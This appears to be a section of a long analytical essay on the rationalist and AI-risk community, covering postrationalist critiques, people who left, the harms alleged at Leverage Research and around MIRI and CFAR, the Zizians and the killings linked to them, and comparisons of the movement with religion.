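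That does not refute the claim about incentives. AI companies had much more money at stake by 2025 than in 2019, so their leaders had more reason to promise AGI soon. The forecast that provoked the essay extends to about 2039. In a survey Taylor cited, 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, and that period has not quite ended either. But her theory implies that most forecasts made around 2019 should have been too early. The forecasters who misjudged the Olympiad underestimated progress, and so did Ajeya Cotra when she estimated how fast algorithms would improve.

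### The postrationalists

Postrationalists came out of the rationalist community and reject parts of its outlook. One of them, eigenrobot, writes in *A postrationalist syllabus* that they aim to understand rationality more broadly and subtly, not to abandon reason, despite what the name suggests. He ranks Sarah Perry first among their influences, a blogger who used anthropology to explain how rituals that look irrational can be useful. A wedding ceremony, for example, makes a couple's promise harder to break, even though it tells nobody anything new about them.

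eigenrobot ranks David Chapman second. Chapman has a doctorate in AI from MIT and writes about how people find meaning. He does not dispute Bayes' rule. He denies that it amounts to a complete theory of knowledge, for two main reasons.

One objection is that Bayes' rule applies only after someone has framed the problem. A doctor can use it to revise the odds that a patient has a particular disease when a test comes back positive. It doesn't help her decide which diseases to consider, which tests to invent, or whether "disease" is a useful way to describe what is wrong. In Chapman's experience, finding a good way to state a problem is often most of the work of solving it. He calls the skill of choosing and adapting such frameworks meta-rationality.

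His other reason is technical. Some rationalists treat probability theory as an extension of logic that also covers uncertain statements. Chapman replies that it extends only the simplest kind of logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". Ordinary reasoning also needs "every" and "some", as in "every drug has some side effect". The standard rules of probability do not say how to learn such a general claim from particular cases. They also do not fit the prime number example. Strictly applied, they give a mathematical statement a probability of 0 or 1 from the start, so they do not allow the sensible move from 50% to 7%.

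Defenders can partly answer both objections. Solomonoff induction, the method Yudkowsky used for setting priors, considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, so nobody has to think of them first. Logicians have also worked out ways to give probabilities to statements with "every" and "some". But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, so a doctor cannot use it today to decide which diseases to consider. MIRI itself treated reasoning about unproved mathematics as an unsolved problem, and one of its technical reports was called *Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*.

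Friedenbach had a related complaint about the Sequences, which emphasize a conflict between Bayesians, who use probability to describe a person's confidence, and frequentists, who use it to describe how often something happens. He said working statisticians use both methods as needed, and that the conflict existed mostly in Yudkowsky's mind. Valentine knew a statistician at the Department of Defense who agreed that people need both methods but said they were different.

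Chapman's criticism applies to the singularity mainly because of the terms that forecasts use. A forecaster can do the arithmetic perfectly and still be wrong if "intelligence" or "AGI" is a poor category. This is a practical problem, since forecasts that define AGI differently are many years apart. The danger could still be real, because a machine doesn't have to fit anyone's definition to be dangerous.

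Qiaochu Yuan objected to how the forecast affected his life. He was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he began spending time with rationalists in 2013. In 2023 he told Bloomberg Businessweek that once he took seriously the idea that AI might wipe out humanity within twenty years, he quit his degree, stopped planning for retirement, and drifted away from friends who weren't working to prevent it. He thought that people who believe they are preventing the end of the world are easy to manipulate, and that the belief makes it hard to care about anything else.

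His account is not evidence for or against the forecast. But the belief did not justify everything he did because of it, even by the community's own method. A person who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires still has, by her own estimate, a 70% chance of needing her retirement savings. Few people reason this way about a frightening probability, and it is probably harder for those who spend their days among others who are equally frightened.

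*Why I Am Not a Rationalist* gives similar advice. Its writer liked parts of LessWrong but never fully joined, and had friends who warned that it was a cult. The post argues that reasoning far beyond limited data can produce huge errors, and that people choosing how to live should find out how other people's choices turned out. It adds that rationality cannot determine what a person should value. A member replied that the community agreed with much of this. The forum's name implies only that it will make people less wrong, and Yudkowsky has long argued that a perfectly rational machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. These points answer the post's philosophical argument, but the writer's complaint was about how members behaved.

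Tara Isabella Burton's *Rational Magic* (2023), published in The New Atlantis, is the best-known outside account of the postrationalists. Burton, who writes about religion, describes a Silicon Valley culture that had turned from reason towards mysticism and ritual. A young man she calls Vogel, who had been very depressed, told her that reading Nietzsche "broke open a shell in my heart". She thinks many young intellectuals no longer believe that clever people with the right mental tools can save the world, and that they blame this belief, along with the high value placed on personal independence, for making modern life lonely.

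Her reporting also complicates the idea that the postrationalists discovered ritual after leaving. *Silicon Valley's Pseudo-Religious Awakening* (Mosaic, 2023) describes the Secular Solstice, a New York ceremony with battery-operated candles that she attended in 2018 while writing about the rationalists. So the community already had its own ceremonies, and some members must have wanted more than lessons in probability before anyone called them postrationalists.

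Burton's explanation covers people who felt that something was missing. It fits Yuan fairly well but Chapman less well, because Chapman makes a specific argument about logic, and whether that argument is sound doesn't depend on how happy people at LessWrong are. Grouping the two together makes it too easy for rationalists to dismiss Chapman's argument as an expression of dissatisfaction.

### Leaving over conduct

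One member left because he had come to believe that the people around him mostly wanted money and power, as he explained in "Saying goodbye", an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He still thought the chance of AI turning on people was not negligible, and he was disturbed that companies might be making systems that suffer. He condemned the American attempt to beat China to AGI and said that efforts such as *AI 2027* had encouraged it.

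He wrote that every rationalist-linked hedge fund he knew of had questionable ethics, and that many effective altruists had promoted worthless digital coins to sell at the top. He said people working on AI safety had made tens of millions of dollars. He gave the community one last chance by going to two of its gatherings, LessOnline and Manifest, where he says most people admitted to such motives if he pressed them a little. Then, through a dating app, he met a woman who thought AI was dangerous and wanted a job at Anthropic. She told him she wanted to secure her share of the future before it was too late. He left the group chats and broke off many friendships. He made an exception for Yudkowsky, who seemed to him to have resisted the temptation.

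The post includes no fund names or documents, so outsiders can't check the accusations. One reader replied that most effective altruists work on global health, animals or other causes, and that nearly all who do this work directly are paid little. This is a good defence of effective altruism as a whole, but not of the part the author knew, where AI companies had hired many members and paid them well.

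His complaint is related to Taylor's. Taylor thought money made people exaggerate how soon AGI would come, while he thought the danger was real and people were using it to get rich. If he is right, a researcher who warns about AI while taking a high salary from an AI company may sincerely believe the warning and still do harm.

Michael Vassar, who was president of the Singularity Institute around 2010, also still accepts much of the forecast, though he condemns some of the people involved. Shapira interviewed him in August 2026 and summed up his probability of doom by 2050 as "in the tens of percents". Vassar himself did not think p(doom) was a useful way to frame the question. He gave disaster a single-digit chance by 2027, and said he had usually spread the risk fairly evenly over the century, with slightly more of it between 2030 and 2045.

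He also distinguished human extinction from loss of control, which a single probability of doom combines. He thought there was still a noticeable chance that no humans would be left in 2050. But he expected that, unless something prevented it, people would have lost any meaningful part in decisions by then, though China might be able to resist. Fernando Borretti has a similar fear, that people will hand over control without any attack by the machines.

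Yet he told Shapira that the people campaigning for a pause in AI development "are definitely bad" and that they know it. He claimed that nobody who calls for international cooperation on AI believes it makes humanity more likely to survive, and he blamed the attempt to make AI a political issue on weakness and cowardice. He was less harsh about the idea of a pause, though he opposed that too.

Vassar can't know what all these strangers secretly believe. Elmore's conduct suggests that she, at least, is sincere. She argues openly for a pause, gives her reasons, and criticises people on her own side who she thinks have avoided the question of public consent. A critic can think that a treaty would fail, or would give governments dangerous power, without thinking its supporters are lying.

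Vassar's distrust of groups goes back further. Almost thirty years ago, he said, Hanson pointed him to an economics paper about "noise traders", investors who buy and sell on mistaken beliefs. The paper shows that such investors can last, partly because they take bigger risks without realising it and sometimes earn more as a result. He thinks that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has ever fully absorbed this lesson. As an example of a market that stayed wrong, Vassar described betting against the aircraft maker Boeing in March 2020, after complaining for years that investors overvalued it. The idea supports Taylor's suspicion that people can keep benefiting from a mistaken belief, but it applies equally to people who are sure that AI is safe.

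### Who writes a farewell

Nobody has counted the people who have left, and it would be hard to decide whom to count. Friedenbach stopped running a group and announced his last post, but Taylor left an employer and kept publishing on LessWrong, and Vassar still argues about AI with people he has known for nearly twenty years. According to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, several of LessWrong's top writers, including Scott Alexander and Luke Muehlhauser, had started their own blogs within a few years of its founding. They left the site but kept its outlook, so a fall in the forum's active users could mean that the movement was shrinking or that it was spreading.

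Public farewells are also a poor sample of departures. Suppose 1,000 people leave, 900 because of a new job, a baby or boredom, and 100 because they have come to disagree. If one in 300 of the first group and one in ten of the second write about leaving, there will be 13 farewells, and ten of them will describe a disagreement. Someone who read only the farewells would think that about three quarters of the leavers left because they disagreed, when only one in ten did.

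The sample could also mislead in the other direction. Friedenbach and "Saying goodbye" both addressed the community being left, so the two writers still thought its members might listen. People who were more disgusted, or who depended on the community for a job or a home, had good reason to say nothing.

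## Mental breakdowns, controlling groups and violence

Some people who had kept quiet when they left spoke up years later. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former employee of Leverage Research, a small institute on the edge of the rationalist community, published a long account of the harm she said it had done her. Days later Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher who had doubted that AGI was near, wrote that most of the same things had happened around MIRI and CFAR. Their complaints were about the organisations and the life around them, and don't settle whether AI is dangerous.

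Both accounts reflect a suspicion that people are harmed by believing an event will soon decide the fate of the world. The proposed mechanism has four parts. If humanity's fate will be settled soon, jobs and family seem trivial. If very few people can help, each of them bears enormous responsibility. If society is wrong about the most important question, its rules and experts lose their authority. And if a person's colleagues are also her housemates and friends, she has nobody outside the group to tell her that something is wrong. Only the first part needs to involve AI, and even there another great cause could take AI's place.

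### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders, a philosopher, ran Leverage from a series of shared houses, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland. AI was one of several causes. Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* quotes an early employee who used to tell recruits they could work on AI, ageing, factory farming or the decline of modern society. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a former insider's list of facts, describes the aim as taking over American or world government to improve it. Members thought Leverage was the only organisation with a plan that could work.

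The plan began with changing the staff themselves. Trainers used Anders's theory of psychology in long "debugging" sessions to find and remove whatever held a person back. Curzi wrote that saving the world depended on "a team of highly moldable young people self-transforming into Elon Musks". Trainers often lived with the people they worked on, or decided their funding. A supervisor told her that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived. She said Anders had people who left sign an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the group.

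The theory alone could do harm. In one exercise, a person resolved to be truthful and then said what she "really" believed. Someone who was only annoyed one afternoon might say that she did not love her partner, and then end the relationship.

Leverage's researchers later took up bodywork, a kind of therapeutic touch, and came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny unconscious signals. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor, but over time many of them took it more literally, and rival factions eventually fought each other with occult rituals. *Crying Through the Walls*, Morris's critical summary of Laurenson's reporting, says that "emergency" became a common word for an employee who was screaming or convulsing and needed hours or days of help.

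Other people corroborated part of this. A man who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 wrote in the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* that people there worked about 80 hours a week and planned to become figures like Musk. He had not come across talk of demons or a secrecy agreement, which fits reports that the worst period was 2018 and 2019. Leverage's former head of operations published a defence of what the group had attempted. Experiences varied, partly because Leverage kept its research teams' work secret from each other, so people on the healthier teams could not see what was happening in the others.

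### Taylor's account and the replies

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she says that in 2017 the leaders came to expect AGI earlier and research became secret. She says they told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, arguing that open discussion among rationalists might bring it sooner.

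In October 2017 she had a psychotic break after taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several problems in her mind at once. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and for days she was afraid to move in case she hurt somebody. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and then two weeks in a halfway house. She asks whether her belief that she had destroyed parts of the world was surprising, given that she had spent over a year among people who urged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post could destroy the world.

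That is the most direct evidence in these accounts that the forecast itself did harm, because the delusion matches the warnings. It does not prove that the forecast caused the illness, since delusions commonly draw on whatever a person has been thinking about. A devout person may fall ill for reasons unrelated to her faith and still fear that she has damned the world.

Taylor also said that hospitals had admitted at least three other people from the immediate circle of MIRI and CFAR for psychiatric treatment. But she thought ordinary companies often damaged their employees too, and she didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

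Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, offered a different explanation in a comment. He said that most, perhaps all, of the people Taylor described had been involved with Michael Vassar's circle or with the Zizians, a group around a blogger called Ziz. According to Alexander, Vassar taught that society was thoroughly corrupt and encouraged people to break free of it through intense conversation and sometimes drugs. Vassar's circle was linked to MIRI and CFAR because it recruited from the same network. Alexander also thought MIRI had been right to treat Taylor's talk of demons as a medical matter.

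Alexander said he lacked hard evidence for all of this. He later added an update after speaking to Vassar, who disagreed with him. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related breakdowns around 2017 in one part of the network, and that Vassar might not have been a central member of that group. Alexander still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had spread through the group, and Vassar still denied it. Another person who had a breakdown that year wrote that Vassar had nothing to do with causing it. He also said that Vassar deliberately sought out people with a temperament psychologists associate with psychosis, so illness could be common among Vassar's friends even if he didn't cause it.

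Taylor answered that Alexander could not consistently blame Vassar for people's psychosis and dismiss Leverage's fear of harmful mental influence. If a few conversations with one man can make people psychotic, Taylor argued, that fear was less silly than everyone was saying. Alexander admitted that his position was somewhat inconsistent and said he preferred that to settling the matter too early. A third reader suggested that the two views could be reconciled, since there might be a very few people who can do this kind of harm.

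Alexander's comment changed how readers saw the post. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor reported that her post had fallen from above 200 points before he replied to 61, while his comment had 382. But the two explanations are compatible, since someone already frightened by MIRI's secrecy might be more receptive to the idea that every institution is corrupt, and more willing to try drugs as a remedy.

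Nate Soares, who led MIRI, wrote that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. People disagreed more sharply about CFAR. An anonymous commenter claimed that at least four people who had worked with CFAR or MIRI in some capacity, and who had not listened to Vassar, had psychotic episodes. One longtime CFAR employee said he knew of no such episodes among its current or former staff. A second, who had run the workshops, did not recognise several of the commenter's other claims, but he confirmed that CFAR had required its staff to attend group sessions that depended on emotional openness. When he stayed away for several months, his managers eventually told him that attendance was part of the job.

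### Brennan's interviews

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), published in the magazine Asterisk, is the most careful comparison of the groups. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with various groups and others who remembered the community's early years. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners and the father of their child's best friend. These ties gave Brennan access that an outsider would not have had, but they also meant that the sample consisted of people willing to talk to a friend.

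Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which did no harm as far as Brennan knows. Apart from Leverage and the Zizians, the main example is Black Lotus, a Burning Man festival camp that based its system of ideas on a role-playing game. Its leader, Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, taught that everybody acts from hidden selfish motives. He also persuaded some followers that he was a genius held back by depression, and that any sacrifice to cure it would be worthwhile.

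The groups attracted similar people. Brennan thinks the Sequences promise that anyone who learns the art of thinking can join the small elite that shapes the future, and that this appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or struggling to pay rent. A disproportionate number were transgender, and their families had often cut them off. People in these circumstances are easier to mistreat and less able to leave.

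Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the core of the trouble in their case, although scholars often treat a cult's beliefs as secondary to isolation, exhaustion and a manipulative leader. Brennan blames the combination of taking ideas seriously, which means acting on everything that follows from them, and agency, a readiness to do unusual things to reach a goal. Rationalists admire both habits, which helped them to take COVID-19 seriously early on. But when people abandon ordinary behaviour, a mistake in their theory becomes a mistake in how they treat others. Taylor told Brennan that some rationalists who reject the experts cannot form good conclusions alone, and so "they do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

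AI is one source of extreme stakes. Many members expect extinction unless somebody makes a heroic effort, and most of them lack the skills to work on the problem. Brennan says some fell into endless self-examination because they believed their depression or poor concentration was keeping them from preventing the end of the world. But Dill reasoned the same way about his own recovery, and Leverage did so about a dozen causes. The AI forecast is a strong version of a belief that can do this damage, but other beliefs clearly can too.

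Brennan's best evidence is a comparison of how people in different groups spent their days. At Benton House, an early group home meant to recruit talented young rationalists, residents learned to drive, got programming jobs and played games. One of them, Mike Blume, arrived depressed and unemployed and got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it. He recovered, works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety. High stakes, shared housing and a vulnerable resident did not lead to harm there. In the groups that did cause harm, members remembered tense conversations, up to ten hours long, about whether eating the last crisp was a sign of disloyalty.

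The same contrast appeared inside Leverage. Teams with a practical goal, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while the teams that spent their days examining one another did not. The teams shared a founder and a mission, so neither can explain the difference. Brennan's explanation is that programmers can see when their code doesn't run, but nothing outside the group can show that a theory about someone's hidden motives is wrong. However, people chose their teams, and more stable people may have preferred to work on the cryptocurrency.

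In these accounts, isolation made things worse. Leverage gave its researchers meals, transport and housing, and handled their post. Other rationalists added to the isolation by making Leverage staff defend their employer at parties, until the staff stopped coming. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, he asked several others what they thought and sent the one who agreed with him to talk to her. When asked how to tell whether a project is a cult, one interviewee first mentioned whether you leave the house regularly.

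### The Zizians

Outsiders gave the Zizians their name. The authorities describe Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a transgender woman, as the group's leader. Her lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. According to New Humanist, the group has never had more than a dozen members, most of them trans. LaSota attracted them through a blog about decision theory and the treatment of animals. She considered eating meat akin to murder and believed that a superintelligence would agree and punish people who ate it.

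LaSota and her friends were at first welcome at rationalist gatherings, where they gained a reputation for taking thought experiments literally. They came to see MIRI and CFAR as corrupt, split off, and were no longer welcome. In 2019 several of them wore masks and handed out pamphlets against both organisations at a CFAR event held at a camp. The camp's administrators called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested the protesters.

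Four violent incidents followed. The Associated Press, in WTOP's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026), links the group to six deaths:

| Date | Who died | Allegations and charges |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, California | A member of the group | Her landlord, Curtis Lind, shot her during what prosecutors call an attack on him; two members await trial over the attack |
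| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026; she denies it |
| 17 January 2025, California | Curtis Lind, shortly before he was due to testify | Prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder with killing him |
| 20 January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder; prosecutors want the death penalty |
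| 20 January 2025, Vermont | Ophelia Bauckholt, Youngblut's companion | A border agent shot her in the same exchange |

Two of the six dead belonged to the group and four were outsiders, so "six deaths" does not mean six murders by Zizians. New Humanist gives a total of at least seven without listing them. It also describes a follower's suicide years before the killings, which would account for the difference. Taylor mentions two suicides that she associates with LaSota's circle, though nobody has shown that the group caused either. Including both would bring the total to eight.

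Much of the case against Michelle Zajko is still allegation. The district attorney said that she had not acted alone, and that if she did not fire the gun, she was aligned with whoever did. He also conceded that there was no "smoking gun", according to Barmann (2026) in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that Zajko's mother texted her hours before the shooting to try to make peace. Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself.

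Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks on his property. The state charged them with trespassing and with gun and drug offences, and LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive. A year later seven members were in jail in three states, and none had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). The Maryland court had postponed the state trial until June, and the charges were still pending late that month. LaSota will represent herself in the federal case, according to Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (12 November 2026). None of these reports mentions a verdict in any of the killings.

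Brennan says the violence happened because the members believed an obscure form of decision theory, according to which they should always escalate when threatened. This resembles a more respectable policy, never giving in to blackmail, which is one of the answers to Roko's basilisk. But that policy works only if the other side can predict it and would change its plans as a result. An officer who stops a car doesn't know the driver's decision theory, so escalating doesn't deter the officer and can get people killed.

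Brennan is less consistent about how sure they are. They call anything they say about the Zizians speculative, since the group has no former members to interview, and in the next paragraph call the evidence for this explanation "unequivocal". The best support for it is Snyder's case. He seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so if he did kill Lind, a controlling leader and a shared house can't be the main reason. New Humanist gives more weight to circumstances. The members felt excluded, could not afford housing in the Bay Area, and lived in boats and then in trucks. The magazine also suggests that some Zizians had learned to suppress the sense most people have that something is wrong when an argument leads to a monstrous conclusion. On either account, the harmful belief was about how to respond to threats, and a person could reject it while accepting every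 forecast of AGI.

### Are these numbers high?

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Murder and abuse happen everywhere, and journalists write more about them when the suspects follow a particular philosophy.

Checking this requires a count of the people at risk. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 young adults have a first psychotic episode each year. Taylor's cluster, covering 2017 to 2019, has at least four hospital admissions, her own included. Treating them all as first episodes, which they may not have been, the number to expect over three years depends on who belongs to the community:

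| Who counts | People | Expected episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A close circle around MIRI and CFAR | 100 | 0.15 |
| "Many hundreds", Anna Salamon's phrase for the community in 2021 | say 700 | 1 |
| Everyone who took the 2016 LessWrong survey | 3,060 | 4.6 |

Four cases is about 27 times the expected number on the first line and slightly below the expected number on the last. Taylor said the people belonged to the immediate circle, which favours the first line, but she defined that circle after the breakdowns, when it is easy to choose a boundary that includes the people known to have fallen ill. She will also not have heard of every case. A community that attracts people who are already struggling would have a high rate even if it helped them.

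Counting groups is no easier. A commenter in the discussion of Curzi's essay thought there were about 50 small rationalist and effective altruist groups in 2021. Brennan's half dozen would be 12% of that, but Brennan's list covers many years and includes groups that harmed nobody. Nobody knows what share of comparable groups, such as start-ups whose founders live together or activist collectives, go wrong in similar ways. If it is one in ten, the rationalists are ordinary, but if it is one in 200, they have a serious problem. The killings can't show whether rationalist groups go wrong unusually often, because they all involve one group of about a dozen people and so count statistically as a single event.

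For a fair test, researchers could start with a list made before anyone knew who would come to harm, such as everyone who attended a CFAR workshop in one year, and follow those people alongside similar applicants who never went. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the claim that these beliefs helped to hurt particular people, but not that the community hurts more people than other communities do.

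### What has changed

Leverage broke up in 2019. Its smaller successor, which kept the name Leverage Research, says it has learned from what went wrong and now has set working hours, clear reporting lines, a narrower purpose and a separation between work and private life. CFAR's leaders said in 2021 that they had stopped expecting staff to share one story about its mission. CFAR has admitted serious failures over Dill, but it denies knowingly tolerating abuse and says it acted as soon as it found out. Alexander banned Vassar from meetups linked to his blog.

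Separate organisations made these decisions. Salamon wrote in 2021 that nobody she knew of was putting in the effort needed to safeguard the whole community, and that people disagreed about which safeguards would be good. Others in the same discussion proposed outside audits of small groups and spoken warnings to newcomers at public events.

Brennan mostly advises individuals to keep friends outside the movement, keep therapy apart from work and housing, and distrust a long abstract argument if it concludes that they may hurt somebody. Brennan also wants the community to stay in touch with people in bad groups, to be honest that most members will never get a job in AI safety, and to talk more about "ethical injunctions", things a person should refuse to do however good the argument for doing them seems. Taylor suggested that people spend less time analysing one another's minds and more time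 studying how groups and institutions behave, where events are easier to check.

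## Comparisons with religion and charges of ideology

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's offices, and prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. According to RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. In January he had told a podcast that Yudkowsky had influenced him. Yudkowsky condemned the attack. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote on X that people who preach for "an apocalypse cult" are responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson.

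Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he benefits if people think of Yudkowsky as a cult leader. But people with no such stake had made the comparison for years. LessWrong members heard it so often that some began writing "cult" as "phyg", with each letter shifted thirteen places in the alphabet, to keep search engines from linking the word to the site. LessWrong's own list of criticisms mentions the joke and also addresses the accusation that the forum is close to the far right.

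### The comparison with religion

When LessWrong was a year old, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil in detail with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as the Book of Revelation (*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, 2010). In the ancient texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world, but God will soon defeat evil and give the righteous perfect bodies in which to live for ever. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the problem is the body, which learns slowly, forgets and dies. They predict that machines will soon become enormously intelligent, that people will copy their minds into them, and that computers will simulate the dead well enough to bring them back. In both, the ending is certain, because either God has planned it or technological progress guarantees it.

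Geraci thought belief in these predictions would affect what governments and companies fund, whether or not the predictions were accurate, and he wanted people to debate them openly. He did not argue that their resemblance to religious ideas makes them false. He pointed to Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas made it easier to accept robots without any story about the end of the world. Shinto priests performed rituals in some factories when the first industrial robots arrived.

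His comparison fits Kurzweil's followers better than Yudkowsky's. Moravec expected antisocial software to disappear because it would sell poorly. Yudkowsky expects the machines to kill everyone unless people stop building them, and he sees no law of progress that guarantees a good outcome.

The anthropologist Beth Singler's paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the basilisk, an imagined machine that punishes people who knew about it and did not help create it, as an example of implicit religion, in which people who think of themselves as secular reason in religious ways. The likeness is close, since the basilisk threatens only people who have heard of it, much as some Christians hold that God will not condemn people who never heard the gospel. But few rationalists accepted Roko's argument for the basilisk, the idea of theirs that looks most like hell.

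Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI resembles a millenarian project, one that awaits a total change in the world, because human-level AI always seems to lie in the future. The comparison fits the failed predictions of the early 2000s well, but it is less apt now because forecasters, unlike people waiting for the Second Coming, can check partial results such as the Olympiad gold medals.

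Journalists also compared the rationalists to a religion. In 2012 Nitasha Tiku profiled the New York rationalists for the New York Observer under the headline *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*. Cade Metz went further in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), calling Lighthaven, the Berkeley conference campus, a temple. He described the stained glass in its tallest building, which is named after Bayes, and the Tuesday evenings when people discuss the Sequences, "almost like a Bible study". At the winter solstice ceremony, Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who later studied the community's cults, warned the audience that if humanity fails, all the children will die and so will everyone else. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who had spent a summer at Lighthaven, said that she and others wanted "to work on something mythic".

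Metz quoted Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, who said that "religion is text and story and ritual". That definition is broad enough to include a university with a founding charter and a graduation ceremony. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, went further. Citing the billions of dollars at stake and the effect on people's lives, he asked "how much more cult-y does it have to be", and answered that it would not take much. He added that cultish religions get people to ignore present problems for the sake of "some fantastical future".

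Epstein treats the subject with some humour in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, where he recalls his teacher, an atheist rabbi, saying of God, "I never said there wouldn't be one in the future." But his two points about the rationalists don't settle much. Oil companies also have billions of dollars and change people's lives, and they aren't called cults for it. The rationalists neglect the present for a fantasy only if the future they fear is a fantasy, and that is in dispute.

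A feature-by-feature comparison is more useful than the word "cult":

| Feature | Apocalyptic religion | Rationalists |
|---|---|---|
| An end time | God will soon end the present world | Superintelligence, which many expect within decades |
| Salvation or ruin | Eternal life or judgement | An end to ageing and disease, or extinction |
| An elect | The righteous, whom God will reward | People who see the danger, though they would die with everyone else |
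| Founding texts | Scripture that God revealed | The Sequences, which appeal to argument and experiment |
| Certainty | God has fixed the outcome | Stated probabilities of doom, from about 5% to near-certainty |
| Dispute | Believers argue about what the revelation means | Members also argue about whether the founder is right |
| Revision | Followers often reinterpret a failed date | Forecasters publish new dates and explain the change |

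The first four rows match wholly or partly, and the last three mostly do not. But the community does not always live up to the last three. A stated probability is no better than a prophecy if nobody can score it, and Yudkowsky has offered few that can be scored. Members do publish long attacks on one another's forecasts. Yet in his recorded October 2025 conversation with Metz, Jessica Taylor and Michael Vassar, Davis complained that LessWrong had just banned one of its sharpest commenters because Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, could not help reading the commenter's questions as sneers.

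Taylor gave an example of honest revision, in which Yudkowsky publicly admitted that he was wrong to expect AI to shoot past the whole range of human ability. She also remembered an exchange closer to belief in an elect, when a leader of MIRI or CFAR told her around 2016 or 2017 that humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally.

### What the members answered

Davis met Metz again on 12 August 2025, eight days after the article came out, and published the interview under the name ZMD as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. He asked why Metz had written of "near-religious concerns" about AI rather than just "concerns", and why Metz had said in an audio commentary that the case for AI soon matching the brain was "an argument based on faith".

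Metz answered that nobody knows how to get from present technology to a machine that could destroy humanity, and that ordinary readers need to know this. He added that people in the community use stronger language themselves. Davis cited METR's measurements, which showed that the length of task AI could complete was then doubling about every seven months. Metz replied that trends sometimes stop, and that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down. Davis said that if Metz had written that in the article, "that would have been great".

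Davis had the better of this exchange. Neither making an uncertain argument from a trend nor attacking the trend relies on faith. Davis also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer, who puts the danger above 50% and did not get the idea from the rationalists' Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz, who had broken the story of Hinton's departure from Google, answered that many of Hinton's own students disagree with him. That is true and worth reporting, but it does not make Hinton's view religious.

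One reader of the interview pointed out, as neither man had, that rationalists hear "near-religious" as an insult, but many newspaper readers are religious and might take it to mean only that a concern is about the end of the world or makes heavy moral demands. The San Francisco news site SFist, in *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025), thought the article improved the group's image after the Zizian arrests.

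At the October meeting, Metz asked where the comparison with religion breaks down. Taylor compared the rationalists with Mormons, who also have beliefs about space and the future of humanity. In her view, Mormons call themselves a religion partly because they do not expect to defend those beliefs from accepted scientific premises, whereas rationalists claim that reason alone supports theirs. Davis said people can compare the two groups psychologically and sociologically, but can also read the Sequences and check whether an argument rests on experiments or revelation.

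Metz objected that parts of the Sequences are almost mystical and that members argue over what they mean. Davis agreed that the arguing is like religion, and Taylor agreed that Yudkowsky had borrowed Eastern language such as "the way of the Void". Davis later spoke of "the doomsday cult it turned into", but insisted that "doomsday is still real". Vassar protested when Metz repeated the phrase to them.

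Davis could say both things because how well a group behaves does not determine whether it is right about a danger.

Yudkowsky had written about the risk years before in *Every Cause Wants To Be a Cult* (2007), which begins with an article by Metz, then at The Register, about a secret mailing list of Wikipedia administrators. Yudkowsky argued that any group with a cause drifts towards cultishness, much as a cool house warms up in summer, unless its members keep working to prevent it. He added that calling the cause "rationality" does not stop the drift.

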